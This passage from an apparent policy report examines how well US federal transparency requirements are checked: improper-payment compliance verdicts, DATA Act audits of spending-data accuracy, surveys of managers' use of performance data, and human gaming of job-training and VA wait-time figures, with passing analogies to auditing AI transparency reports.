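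The decline may be brief. The Treasury and the General Services Administration told GAO they would hold reviews in 2026, although the State Department had not set a date by June. A lapse of one year in four would be less serious than a lasting decline. The four agencies also may not represent the rest of the government, because GAO chose them deliberately.

Performance.gov, the public website for federal goals, has had a similar history. In April 2023 GAO criticised OMB for irregular updates on the government's shared priority goals. OMB then published an update every quarter until April 2024, and GAO closed its recommendation. Under the next administration OMB archived the old material and posted a new management agenda, but by June 2026 it had done little else with the site and had not said which of the new goals were the ones the law requires.

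### Yearly verdicts on improper payments

Congress set up a much more regular check on improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Agencies estimated that these totaled about $186 billion in fiscal year 2025. A 2019 law, which replaced earlier improper-payment laws, requires each agency's inspector general to decide every year whether the agency complied with its duties to estimate, report and reduce improper payments.

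OMB divides the duties into ten tests. The simplest require the agency to publish payment information with its annual financial report and put the report on its website. Others require it to assess each large programme for risk, publish an error estimate for the risky ones and set targets for reducing the errors. The hardest requires an estimated error rate below 10 percent in every programme with a published estimate. If one programme fails one test, the whole agency is non-compliant for the year.

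GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026, compiled the verdicts for the 24 largest agencies over 13 years.

| Fiscal year | Agencies that passed | Share of agencies judged |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12 | 50% |
| 2013 | 12 | 52% |
| 2014 | 9 | 38% |
| 2015 | 9 | 38% |
| 2016 | 11 | 46% |
| 2017 | 10 | 42% |
| 2018 | 12 | 50% |
| 2019 | 15 | 63% |
| 2020 | 12 | 50% |
| 2021 | 10 | 42% |
| 2022 | 14 | 58% |
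| 2023 | 13 | 54% |
| 2024 | 12 | 50% |

About half the agencies pass in a typical year, which CRS's *Improper Payments* also found, and the pass rate was the same in 2024 as in 2012. The dip in 2021 coincided with new OMB criteria, so it may reflect a change in the test as much as a change in the agencies. The audits themselves have hardly lapsed, and the only verdict missing in 13 years is the one for the National Science Foundation in 2013. The US Agency for International Development had no staff available to answer its inspector general's questions about 2024, and GAO counted it as a failure. The agency announced that it had stopped its foreign assistance work in July 2025.

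The results for individual tests fit the prediction that organisations seldom skip a document whose absence is obvious. In 2024, 21 of the 24 agencies had posted their financial reports online. But of the 14 agencies that inspectors general judged on publishing estimates, eight failed. Of the 14 with programmes subject to the 10 percent limit, nine had at least one programme above it. That last test measures how well an agency controls its payments, so an agency could report everything honestly and on time and still fail. The headline pass rate therefore understates how well agencies meet their reporting duties.

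An agency must do more each time a programme fails. After one year, it must send Congress and GAO a list of its failing programmes with a plan for each. After two years, it must propose further measures to OMB, and OMB can make the agency put more money into the problem. After three years, it must generally ask Congress to reauthorise the programme or change the law, or else explain how and when it will comply. After four years, it must send Congress and OMB a report on everything it has done so far.

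Agencies complied unevenly with these extra duties. GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026), a follow-up, examined seven agencies with programmes above the 10 percent limit for at least two years running. Six did not send the annual list of failing programmes, largely because OMB had left that duty out of its guidance. Four of the six agencies at the three-year stage filed on time. The Treasury filed about nine months late. The official responsible had left, and the department did not know it had missed the deadline until GAO asked for a copy. All four agencies that reached the fourth year filed their reports.

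Between 2021 and 2024, the error rate fell from 72.8 to 13.5 percent in a Department of Veterans Affairs programme for long-term care and from 31.8 to 6.1 percent in the Children's Health Insurance Programme, but rose from 13.5 to 45.2 percent in a farm disaster programme. The rate for the Earned Income Tax Credit was 27.8 percent in 2021, 33.5 percent in 2023 and 27.3 percent in 2024. The Treasury says that it cannot get the tax credit's rate below the limit unless Congress redesigns the credit. These figures cannot show whether the escalating duties reduced errors, because the results are mixed and no comparable programmes were exempt from the duties. A third of the recommendations that inspectors general made in their 2024 reports repeated ones from earlier years.

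Inspectors general ask much the same questions of the same agencies every year, so their verdicts would show a fall in compliance within a year or so. GAO checked the inventory and the open data law at irregular intervals, and its questions often went unanswered. The inspectors general probably have this advantage because the statute says who does the checking, sets the frequency and makes the verdict public.

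Even a good count of filings doesn't measure their accuracy. When an agency certifies that its procurement data are correct, the certificate counts as filed whether or not anyone examined the data. The Education Department's grants to schools in poor areas had an estimated error rate of 35.7 percent in 2022, their second year above the limit. The department reported a rate of zero for 2023, so the programme avoided the duties that begin after a third year of failure. Its inspector general found the 2023 estimate unreliable because of flaws in how the department had sampled payments and calculated the rate.

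## Audits that test whether the data are accurate

To test whether published figures are accurate, auditors have to compare them with agency records. When GAO did this for USAspending.gov in 2014, it estimated that only 2 to 7 percent of the awards on the site fully matched agency records. Its sample was 385 assistance awards, such as grants and loans, from fiscal year 2012, according to InformationWeek's *GAO Pushes Better Reporting Of Federal Grants Data*.

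In the same audit, GAO found 342 programmes for which agencies had not properly submitted the required information. Many agencies submitted it after GAO told them about the problem. The mismatches were harder to fix because they affected nearly the whole site and nobody could see them without the agencies' files.

Congress passed the DATA Act that year and required each inspector general to test a sample of their agency's data three times. The first reports were due in November 2016, but agencies did not have to submit data under the new rules until May 2017. The inspectors general therefore reported in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

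### From 385 records to an error rate

The inspectors general developed a common method through their joint council, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). Under CIGIE's *Inspectors General Guide to Compliance Under the DATA Act*, which covered the 2017 round, auditors drew a random sample of 385 records from an agency's data for one quarter. Each record describes one transaction, such as a new contract or a change to an existing grant, in up to 57 standard fields, including the amount, the recipient's name and address, and where the work will happen.

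The auditors then compared the fields with their sources. They checked amounts against the agency's accounting system if they trusted it, and against the underlying documents if they did not. They checked recipients' details against the federal register of contractors and grantees. A record was complete if it had every field the law required for that kind of award, and accurate if it was complete and agreed with the sources. It was timely if the agency had reported it within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

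The sample size comes from a standard formula. CIGIE wanted 95 percent confidence that the estimate was within 5 percentage points of the true rate, and assumed that half the records might be wrong, which is the hardest case to estimate:

*sample size = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385*

Once a data set is large, its size has little effect on how many records auditors need to test. In 2021 the Small Business Administration's auditors tested 385 records out of about 3.2 million. Agencies with few records could test a smaller sample, about 278 for an agency with 1,000 records.

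Auditors found in 2017 that nearly 64 percent of 385 Department of Homeland Security transactions contained inaccurate data, according to HSToday. Given the sample size, the rate across all the department's records for the quarter was probably between 59 and 69 percent.

This method can miss serious weaknesses. Auditors did not have to assess the information that recipients enter themselves, which includes all the data on subawards. They also tested whether a field matched its source, so a vague description copied accurately from the agency's files would pass. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, later reviewed 2.4 million transactions on the site and found that just under 97 percent used duplicate descriptions (*Tracking Taxpayer Dollars*).

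### Three rounds of results

GAO's *DATA Act* (2018) summarised reports on the 2017 round from 53 inspectors general, 38 of whom had concluded that their agency's data were not complete, timely, accurate or of good quality. Forty had tested a random sample of records, and more than half of these estimated that at least a quarter of all records were inaccurate, including eight who put the figure above three-quarters. Most of the 40 found far fewer late or incomplete records than inaccurate ones.

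Some of these errors came not from the agencies but from the Treasury's broker, a system that collects agencies' files and adds details from other federal databases. The broker had extracted some of those details incorrectly, and the auditors included its mistakes in their overall error rates.

GAO also drew its own sample from the same quarter's data. It estimated that between 56 and 75 percent of the newly required budget records fully matched agency sources, but only 0 to 1 percent of award records did. The estimate for award records in 2014 was higher, at 2 to 7 percent, although that sample covered only assistance awards.

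Two years later, 37 of 51 inspectors general rated their agency's data as "higher" quality, meaning an error rate of 20 percent or less, according to GAO's *DATA Act* (2020). In 2021 inspectors general used a new scorecard, and 45 of 57 gave their agency one of the top two ratings, "excellent" or "higher", according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022). The share of agencies with a good result rose from 28 percent to 73 percent and then to 79 percent.

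GAO warned in both reports that readers could not directly compare the rounds, because the auditors had changed their methods and agencies had to follow new data standards. Auditors also had a good deal of freedom, since Treasury OIG's *FAEC DATA Act Working Group Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) told them not to hesitate to adapt the working group's audit guide to their own agency's systems.

### Counting records and counting fields

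The most important change came in 2019. In 2017, auditors had counted a whole record as wrong if any field in it was wrong. From 2019, CIGIE had them calculate the share of wrong fields in each record and average those shares.

The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose each record has 40 fields, each field has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and errors occur independently. The average field error rate is 2 percent. The chance that a record contains at least one error is:

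*1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55*

So 55 percent of the records contain an error, and an auditor could truthfully report either figure. The same arithmetic applies to GAO's 2017 finding that almost no award record fully matched its sources. Even if about 89 percent of fields were right, only about 1 percent of records would be free of errors.

POGO's *Spending Data Has Improved—Probably* compares two error rates that the Energy Department's auditors reported in 2019. About 3 percent of fields were inaccurate, but 49 percent of records contained at least one inaccurate field. The field error rate put the department well within the top quality band. If the auditors had applied the same bands to records, the department would have been in the bottom one, which began at 41 percent. If errors had occurred independently across each record's 40 fields, about 70 percent of records would have contained one, so Energy's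 errors were probably somewhat concentrated in the same records.

POGO compared the error rate per field to a newspaper that has a mistake in every article but claims a 1 percent error rate because only one word in a hundred is wrong. The comparison is fair for a reader who needs the whole record, for example to find out which company received a contract and where it did the work. An analyst adding up grant totals needs only the amounts to be right. An average across all fields serves neither reader well. In 2021 the amounts that agencies had committed were among the most reliable fields, while 20 inspectors general found error rates above 15 percent in the recipient's congressional district.

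An auditor of an AI developer's transparency report would have to make the same choice. If one of 40 factual statements in the report was false, the auditor could give an error rate of 2.5 percent or call the whole report wrong. The false statement might also be the only one that mattered, such as the result of a test of whether the model could help someone with biological weapons.

### How much of the improvement was real

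The change of unit could explain most or all of the jump between 2017 and 2019. The top band was also generous, since an agency could get eight fields wrong in every 40-field record and still stay within the 20 percent limit.

The timeliness test also became stricter, because auditors now expected agencies to report contracts within three business days of the award. But the error rates now covered only the data an agency had submitted, so an agency could leave out a large block of spending without raising its rate. In 2019, 14 inspectors general reported missing data, and ten of them still rated the data as higher quality. One agency had left out nearly $10 billion of awards by two of its components.

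Some agencies presented the lower figures as progress. POGO reported that the Interior Department was "very pleased" that its highest error rate was 11 percent, after 38 percent in 2017. But the 2017 figure was the share of records that were inaccurate (145 of 385, according to MeriTalk's *Interior IG Finds Inaccurate DATA Act Information*), while the 2019 figure was the share of fields. Nearly every record would have contained an error in 2019 if the errors were spread evenly, but only 11 percent would have if they were concentrated in as few records as possible. The two figures are therefore consistent with either a large improvement or a large decline in accuracy.

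The Railroad Retirement Board's improvement was almost certainly real, even though its auditors made the same mistake. Its accuracy error rate fell from 91 percent of records in 2017 to 0.43 percent of fields in 2019. Each record had at most 57 fields, so even if every error was in a different record, no more than about 25 percent of records could have been wrong in 2019.

Homeland Security also made progress in matching its award records across files. In 2017, auditors could not match nearly $1.9 billion of its awards, or 38 percent, to records in other files. The department complained that the analysis was too restrictive and said it could reconcile about $1 billion of the total if it allowed small differences and a four-month window, according to Nextgov's *IG Calls Out Homeland Security for ‘Questionable’ Spending Data* (2018). It also began reviewing the mismatches quarterly. By early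 fiscal year 2019 they had fallen to $264 million, or 4 percent, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *DHS Has Made Progress in Meeting DATA Act Requirements But Challenges Remain*, a reprint of the inspector general's summary. The department still reported 67 percent of the sampled data on grants and other assistance late.

GAO reached a similar conclusion about the government as a whole. It drew another sample of its own from data for the summer of 2018 and wrote in the title of its November 2019 report that quality "has improved". Overall, the evidence suggests that quality did improve between 2017 and 2019, but by much less than the headline figures imply.

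Comparing 2019 with 2021 is easier because auditors counted fields in both rounds, but the ratings are still misleading. In 2019 an agency's worst error rate decided its rating. In 2021 the sample results counted for 60 of 100 points, and tests such as whether the agency had submitted its files on time counted for the other 40. Late fields in the sample could lower an agency's score by only about 15 points. The Export-Import Bank reported 74 percent of its sampled fields late and still scored 86, enough for a "higher" rating. The State Department reported 36 percent late and scored 89. Under the 2019 rules the bank would have been in the bottom band and the State Department in the middle one.

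Some other agencies fared worse under the new scorecard. The Defense Department had a worst field error rate of about 14 percent, which would have put it in the top band in 2019, but it scored only 80 and received a "moderate" rating. It lost all eight points available for its pandemic spending data.

GAO published every agency's 2021 error rates, so it is possible to apply the 2019 limit of 20 percent to both rounds.

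| Agencies with an error rate of 20 percent or less | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 44 of 48 (92%) | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Timeliness | 38 of 48 (79%) | 45 of 56 (80%) |
| Accuracy | 42 of 48 (88%) | 49 of 56 (88%) |
| All three | 37 of 48 (77%) | 44 of 56 (79%) |

On this measure, almost nothing changed between the last two rounds. However, the two rounds did not cover exactly the same agencies, and a single cut-off does not show improvement within the top band. Interior's highest error rate, for example, fell from 11 percent to 3.4 percent, and auditors counted fields both times. In 2019, POGO found three large agencies outside the top band: Defense, the Treasury and the National Science Foundation. All three had error rates below 16 percent in 2021, but other agencies did badly enough to offset these gains in the totals. At the Agriculture Department and the Federal Communications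 Commission, auditors found more than two-thirds of the sampled fields inaccurate.

### After the audits ended

The requirement for these audits expired with the 2021 round. In March 2022 GAO asked Congress to extend it. Inspectors general told GAO they would follow up on their earlier recommendations, but few planned to keep testing the data unless the law required it. OMB had also ordered agencies to keep a written plan for the quality of their spending data through at least fiscal year 2021.

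Agencies still certify their own data. According to a 2021 GAO report, a senior official must attest to the accuracy of a submission before it appears on USAspending.gov. Contract data, which feed into the site daily, follow a separate procedure set out in OMB memoranda issued from 2007 to 2011. Each year, an agency is supposed to check 25 key fields in a sample of its contract records and send OMB a signed quality report.

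According to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025), the 24 largest agencies certified that their contract data for fiscal years 2017 to 2022 were on average 97.68 percent accurate, an error rate of about 2.3 percent. When inspectors general tested the same agencies' spending data in 2021, they found higher accuracy error rates at 19 of the 24. The median across the 24 was about 6.5 percent, nearly three times the average rate the agencies had certified. Both rates count fields, but the comparison is rough because the inspectors general also tested grants, covered more fields and counted errors that came from other organisations' systems.

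GAO asked all 70 agencies that reported contract data for fiscal year 2023 for their quality reports. Thirty-six confirmed that they had completed one, 23 said they had not, and 11 did not reply. The missing reports covered less than 1 percent of contract spending, so this gap matters less than it first appears.

The reports agencies filed were a bigger concern, because none of the 24 large agencies met every reporting requirement and 19 filed late, three of them by more than 180 days. OMB staff told GAO that they had no formal procedure for reviewing the reports. The General Services Administration, which runs the contract database, said that collecting and tracking the reports was OMB's job, but OMB said it was not fully responsible.

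Some agencies' own tests were also unsound. The Energy Department kept redrawing its sample until it got the mix of transactions it wanted, so the final sample was not a valid random sample. The procurement staff who did this had no training in sampling and did not consult a statistician. The Department of Health and Human Services had not checked that its reviewers were independent of the officials who had awarded the contracts or entered the data. The department changed its procedures after GAO raised the problem.

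Even so, the agencies' tests are among the few repeated measurements from before and after the inspectors general stopped theirs. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the accuracy of contract signing dates fell from 97.5 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 89.1 percent in 2023, and that of estimated completion dates fell from 98.3 to 83.6 percent. At Health and Human Services, the accuracy of signing dates rose from 77.9 to 88.4 percent, while that of total contract values stayed at about 80 percent.

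The falls in accuracy at Veterans Affairs fit the definition of decay, but they are weak evidence of a general decline. GAO chose these fields because their accuracy had been low for at least two years, so they are not typical. Veterans Affairs also had the best documented procedures for timely and accurate reporting of the five agencies GAO examined, and may have become better at finding errors.

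An average across dozens of fields can also hide a high error rate in one of them. In 2021, the inspector general of Health and Human Services gave the department 99 points out of 100, with an accuracy error rate of 1.5 percent. Yet the department's own reviewers found that the total value was wrong in about a fifth of the contract records they sampled that year. The inspector general's sample may also have contained few contracts.

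### Errors that the audits did not cover

The worst errors on USAspending.gov are in the subaward data, which grant recipients report. Duplicate records are more dangerous than the $1 quintillion subaward, which readers will discard on sight, because each duplicate looks plausible and inflates the totals. GAO estimated that 26 percent of ordinary grant subawards and 11 percent of pandemic-related ones were probably duplicates.

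The end of the audits cannot have caused these errors, because the inspectors general were never required to test subaward data. GAO noted that OMB has since told agencies to hold recipients accountable for reporting subawards and to require complete descriptions in the terms of each grant. Nobody has yet repeated GAO's count of duplicates to see whether this helped.

GAO has found other errors since 2021, but they have the same limitation. In 2023 it reported that some agencies' pandemic spending figures on USAspending.gov did not agree with their own budget and financial reports. This problem already existed in 2021, when inspectors general tested pandemic payments at 31 agencies and four scored zero for such agreement. GAO's *Federal Data* (2026) examined nine databases that agencies use to check whether someone is eligible for federal money, and found missing, invalid or duplicate data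 in all of them. These are not the spending data, so the finding doesn't show whether the spending data have deteriorated. GAO could also link most recipients on USAspending.gov to the federal register by their identification numbers, which is mildly reassuring.

The evidence since 2021 shows that errors persist and that agencies' certificates are a poor substitute for independent tests, but not whether the error rate has risen or fallen. Inspectors general could measure the change by repeating the 2021 tests, since GAO's 2022 report gives a starting figure for each of 56 agencies. They would have to count fields again, and it would be worth counting records as well, as the Energy Department's auditors did in 2019.

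## Surveys of whether officials use the reports

Accurate figures do little good if nobody uses them. GAO surveyed federal managers seven times between 1997 and 2020 about whether they use performance data to make decisions.

GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) reports the latest results. Between July and December 2020, GAO sent an online questionnaire to a random sample of 3,993 of the about 150,000 civilian managers at 24 major agencies, from middle managers to career senior executives. The response rate was 56 percent overall but only 27 percent at the Justice Department. For most questions, managers rated the extent to which something was true on a five-point scale from "no extent" to "very great extent". GAO usually reports the share who chose one of the top two answers.

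The questions concern "performance information", which GAO defined as any data that track progress towards goals or help to assess a programme. This includes unpublished internal figures. A manager could truthfully report heavy use without opening the agency's annual performance report, so the surveys measure something broader than readership of the reports the law requires.

### More measures, little more use

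By 2003 more managers had performance information than in 1997, but their use of it had generally not changed, according to a GAO passage quoted by Federal News Network. The 2007 survey gave much the same result. *Government Performance* (Steinhardt 2008), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that significantly more managers had each of the five kinds of measure GAO asked about, such as measures of outcomes or efficiency. But reported use had not changed significantly for seven of nine management activities. For the other two, managers reported using the data more often to reward staff and less often to adopt new approaches or change how they worked.

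In 2002 OMB introduced a rating system to connect programmes' results to their budgets, but only 23 percent of the managers surveyed knew anything about its details. Of those who did, 26 percent said that managers used the ratings in decisions, and 14 percent thought the system improved performance.

GAO later combined 11 questions into an index of use, which runs from 1 to 5 and starts with the 2007 survey. The table shows the index beside three of the questions that go back to 1997. The percentages are the shares of managers who answered "great" or "very great" extent.

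| Survey | Index of use | Use data to allocate resources | Use data to adopt new approaches or change work processes | Management bases changes to my programme on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | – | 60% | 65% | 17% |
| 2000 | – | 51% | 50% | 16% |
| 2003 | – | 59% | 55% | 24% |
| 2007 | 3.46 | 55% | 51% | 24% |
| 2013 | 3.41 | 57% | 53% | 25% |
| 2017 | 3.39 | 53% | 46% | 25% |
| 2020 | 3.64 | 61% | 60% | 42% |

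The index fell by 0.07 between 2007 and 2017, equivalent to one answer in fourteen moving down one step. The fall was statistically significant, so it counts as decay, but it was very small. The use of performance data for some individual activities fell further. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2017) found that the share of managers using the data to streamline programmes and reduce duplication dropped from 44 percent in 2013 to 33 percent in 2017.

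Despite the 2020 rise, managers reported about as much use for allocating resources and changing work processes that year as in 1997, when the margin of error was about seven points. Only the last column shows a clear gain over the whole period, and most of it came after 2017.

These percentages may understate the growth in use. For the questions on resources and work processes, GAO counted only managers who had performance information, which was 88 percent of managers in 2020. If it did the same in earlier years, the number of managers using performance information could have grown as more of them obtained it, even though the percentage stayed flat.

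### The 2020 rise

Scores rose significantly at 16 of the 24 agencies between 2017 and 2020 and fell significantly at none. The Agriculture Department had the lowest score in 2020, 3.33, and the US Agency for International Development had the highest, 3.91.

GAO did not investigate why scores rose. FedScoop linked the increase to the 2018 evidence act, which contains the OPEN Government Data Act. The timing only partly supports this, because agencies did not have to include the act's main product, a plan for gathering evidence, in their strategic plans until 2022. Alissa Czyz, the GAO official in charge of the survey, thought attention from Congress was a likely motive, according to Nextgov's *More Federal Agencies Report Using Performance Data for Business Decisions, Survey Shows* (2021). The White House had also given agencies 20 data-related actions to take in 2020 and planned to publish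 their progress.

Managers' access to timely data and analytical tools also seems to have improved. Between 2017 and 2020, the share who said performance data arrived in time to be useful rose from 44 to 56 percent, and the share who said managers had the tools to analyse them rose from 33 to 45 percent. The pandemic may also have contributed to the increase, since the 2020 survey took place in its first year, when many agencies had to follow fast-changing figures. If so, some of the increase may have been temporary.

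The response rate fell from 67 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2020, so the survey may have lost managers who cared less about data. But this is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Suppose that use had not changed and that the missing 11 percent of managers would have brought the 2020 average back down to the 2017 level. Their average score, *x*, would have to satisfy:

*(56 × 3.64 + 11 × x) ÷ 67 = 3.39*

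This gives an *x* of about 2.1, close to "small extent" on every question. If the missing managers had instead averaged 3, more than half of the rise would remain. GAO also adjusted its weights for differences in who responded.

GAO does not seem to have repeated the survey since 2020. In September 2025 it wrote that the use of performance information had improved since its September 2021 report, but its main evidence was the 2020 survey. GAO's July 2026 summary of its work on programme performance still cited managers' answers from 2020. The six years since the survey match the longest earlier gap between surveys. Since 2020, the highest-scoring agency has stopped its foreign assistance work, and some others have skipped their strategic reviews.

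### Meetings where leaders go through the data

GAO calls regular progress meetings, such as the quarterly ones on agencies' priority goals, "data-driven reviews". Leaders and programme managers go through the figures, work out why a goal is behind schedule, agree on what to change and follow up later. In 2020, managers whose programmes went through such reviews reported using data much more than other managers did.

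| Extent to which a manager's programmes had data-driven reviews | Average index of use |
|---|---|
| None | 3.21 |
| Small | 3.10 |
| Moderate | 3.59 |
| Great | 3.97 |
| Very great | 4.33 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is more than four times the rise in the government-wide index from 2017 to 2020. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2018) found the same pattern in the 2017 survey. Managers whose programmes had reviews to a small extent scored no higher than those whose programmes had none, so occasional reviews seem to make no difference. Leaders' participation may matter too. Of the managers whose programmes had reviews to a great or very great extent, 87 percent said their agency's leaders took an active part, compared with 30 percent of those with few or no reviews.

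The meetings could well increase use, because a manager who expects a question about a late project has a reason to check the figures beforehand. But the survey cannot show that they do. Leaders may prefer to review programmes that already have good data, such as those that process benefit claims, over programmes like diplomacy, where results are hard to count. A leader who cares about evidence might both hold the meetings and hire managers who like working with numbers. The comparison also covers only the 42 percent of managers who knew about the reviews, and they may be more interested in data than their colleagues.

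The same person also gave both answers. GAO tested 33 other survey questions about good management practice, and each one, taken alone, was associated with a higher index score. When GAO put all 33 into one statistical model, nine still were. Together with a few control variables, the questions explained 80 percent of the variation in managers' scores, while the agency a manager worked for explained only 3 percent by itself. Good practice may really differ that much between managers in the same agency, but some people give high marks to everything, which would produce a similar pattern.

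A better test would compare the same programmes before and after the meetings started or stopped. A break in 2017 could have allowed this comparison. OMB withdrew the previous administration's priority goals that year, and the quarterly review meetings stopped too. OMB planned to resume them in February 2018. The quarterly updates on Performance.gov had already stopped in December 2016. But GAO did not survey managers again until 2020, so nobody can tell whether use fell during the break.

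In 2025 GAO interviewed former OMB officials, former leaders of government-wide goals and outside specialists. Some of the former officials said that goals made the most progress when senior leaders paid attention and understood the measures. GAO did not check these opinions, and many interviewees were judging their own work.

In 2018 GAO recommended that OMB learn from the agencies whose survey results stood out and share their methods with the rest. By July 2025 OMB had not consulted those agencies, although it later told GAO that it had circulated a guide to good practice in March 2025.

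### Using data and only reporting them

Donald Moynihan, a public administration scholar, has studied why officials who produce performance data often do nothing with them. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2009), he described four ways officials respond to a reporting requirement. Purposeful users look for ways to improve the programme, passive users do the minimum the rule demands, political users select figures that help them win support or money, and perverse users game the numbers. A manager in any of these groups could honestly tell GAO that they use performance information.

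In *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu analysed data from GAO's surveys. Managers who had worked on the plans and reports required by the 1993 law, or on OMB's rating system, were generally no more likely than other managers to use the data to run their programmes. They were more likely to use the data to refine goals and measures, which mainly served the reporting system. Managers used data in decisions more when their leaders were committed to results, when supervisors regularly discussed the data with staff, and when they could link a measure to actions they could take.

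The 2010 revision did better. Moynihan and Alexander Kroll found in *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (2016) that managers with more exposure to its priority goals and quarterly reviews reported using data more. Both studies share the weaknesses of the GAO surveys they rely on, but together they suggest that having to discuss a report with a superior encourages managers to use data more than preparing the report does. If that also holds for AI, incident reports sent to a state office may have little effect unless a senior official regularly asks what is in them.

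### Readers outside the agencies

Evidence about outside readers is much thinner. For *Managing For Results* (2013), GAO interviewed staff from 13 congressional committees and people from 10 academic, advocacy and other organisations about Performance.gov. GAO had picked them as likely users and asked them to look at the site beforehand, so the interviews could not show whether they would have visited it unprompted. OMB had not yet tested the site with users, although it had been public for almost two years. OMB staff said they had concentrated on meeting the legal requirements.

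A test in September 2013 found that Performance.gov did not explain its purpose clearly and had problems with its search function, charts and accessibility. According to GAO's *Performance.gov* (2016), OMB and the General Services Administration had still not fixed all of these problems almost three years later. They tracked 18 of 24 recommended measures of the site's performance, up from 15 in 2013, but had set no goals for them. Staff blamed a lack of money. The site was due to receive about $1 million from a federal fund for online services in fiscal year 2016, but the General Services Administration spent $700,000 of it on other things.

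The agencies then interviewed users and tested prototypes with them for a redesign in 2018. In 2020, 22 percent of managers said that their agency's performance information was easily accessible to the public to a great or very great extent, the highest share since GAO first asked in 2013. About a third of managers used evidence to tell the public how a programme was doing, according to FedScoop's *GAO survey of federal managers suggests progress needed on evidence-based policymaking*.

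The 1993 law was also supposed to help Congress decide what to fund. In a 2026 commentary, the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense recalled an early warning, reported by CRS, that the law would remain "largely a paper exercise" unless results had more influence on funding. The group thinks Congress still has not learned to use the results, although agencies have learned to measure their work. It does not support this with a count of decisions. Agencies may be partly responsible, since GAO reported in July 2026 that Congress often lacks the data it needs to improve individual programmes.

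The clearest examples of outside use of USAspending.gov come from specialists such as POGO. Its review of award descriptions shows that a determined group can work with the data, but POGO was checking the data's quality, not using it to make a decision about a programme. Community groups made more practical use of mortgage data when they opposed bank mergers.

### The limits of managers' answers

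GAO has said that its questionnaire collects managers' "observations and perceptions", and GAO did not check the 2020 answers against any records. Managers know that the law expects them to use performance data, so they have a reason to say that they do. The scale also has no fixed meaning, so a manager who looks at a chart every week and changes nothing may choose "great extent", as may one who has closed a failing office because of the figures. If training makes managers more aware of what good use involves, they may even rate themselves lower as they improve.

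Audits of individual programmes show that some officials use performance data, but not how many do. In 2026 GAO examined 15 programmes that serve only pregnant women, young children and their families, and found that 12 had processes for setting goals, collecting data and using the data to judge progress. GAO also found that NASA's leaders review data on acquisition projects, which have a history of rising costs and delays, and that Treasury leaders used figures on environmental goals when they prepared the department's 2024 budget request.

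An auditor could measure use more directly by examining decisions instead of asking officials for their opinions. Much as inspectors general traced spending records back to their sources, the auditor could take a random sample of budget changes or cancelled projects and search the briefing papers and minutes for the figures that officials had discussed. Officials can cite figures to justify a choice they have already made, so the auditor would also need to check whether the data arrived before the decision.

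## Investigations of manipulated performance figures

When a figure affects a manager's budget or bonus, the manager has reason both to pay attention to it and to distort it. Some of the best evidence of distortion comes from federal job training, veterans' health care and large government computer projects, where investigators could compare organisations' own files with what those organisations had reported.

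### Job training

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres that trained poor people for work, with the aim of raising their earnings for years afterwards. Measuring this effect was expensive because it required knowing what participants would have earned without the training. A randomised trial at 16 centres took seven years and cost more than $21 million. The Labor Department therefore relied on quicker measures, mainly the share of participants who had a job on the day their centre formally ended their enrolment.

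Centres that beat their targets received extra money. The economists Courty and Marschke (2011) found in *The JTPA Incentive System* that awards in 1987 averaged 7 percent of a centre's budget and went as high as 57 percent. Centres could spend up to 30 percent of an award on staff pay, though there is little evidence that they paid that much in bonuses. Awards also brought professional recognition, and local politicians cited them as proof of success in fighting poverty.

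Centre staff could manipulate the figures because they chose each trainee's exit date. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept people on their books for two or three years after last contact, apparently to avoid recording them as failures. The department responded by making centres remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days, but staff could still choose the date within those 90 days that made their results look best. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) showed that, on average, staff removed trainees who had a job at the end of training on the day it ended. They kept the others on the books until they found work, or until the 90th day if they had found none by then.

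The two economists found this by comparing dates in the individual records collected for the randomised trial; no whistleblower or auditor had exposed it. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports an average employment rate of 47.0 percent on the day training ended and 58.3 percent on the exit dates that staff chose. Every job in the higher figure was real, and some waiting was reasonable, since people need time to find work. But one day in a job counted as a success, and about a quarter of those employed at exit had left or lost their jobs three months later.

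Staff also moved failures between years. Each June, when the programme year ended, a centre had some unemployed people whose 90 days had not run out, and it could count them in the old year or the new one. A centre above its target could afford to count this many at once:

*unemployed people to remove now = (employed exits ÷ target rate) − total exits*

If 130 of the 200 people who had left a centre were employed and its target was 60 percent, the centre could remove 16 more people without jobs from its rolls and still win its award. A centre just above its target would keep people without jobs enrolled. A centre that had already missed its target would remove them all, so that they would not count against it the next year. The records fit this pattern. It is hard to explain as good teaching, because how much help people need does not depend on their centre's score for the year.

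Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that the timing of exits damaged the training itself and was not just harmless bookkeeping. The centres that timed exits most aggressively produced the smallest earnings gains. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less. The economists think staff were managing the caseload when they could have been helping trainees. A badly run centre might both teach poorly and chase awards, which could also explain the differences between centres, but the June results are harder to explain that way.

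In 1990 the department began to replace the exit-day measures with employment and earnings over the following three months. Courty and Marschke then surveyed the centres from the trial by telephone. Of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant question, nine said that staff had started to keep in touch with people until the new measurement date. One centre called its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and then stopped. Another offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances until week 13. This help may have kept some people in work, but the cut-off suggests that the centres were also trying to improve their scores. A successor programme extended the follow-up period to six months in 2000.

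### Veterans' waiting times

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set a goal of giving patients an appointment within 14 days. It counted the wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen, which a scheduler entered by hand. The goal was in employees' performance contracts, and at the Phoenix hospital system, reported waits were one factor in leaders' awards and pay rises. The director there had made faster access to primary care a "Wildly Important Goal".

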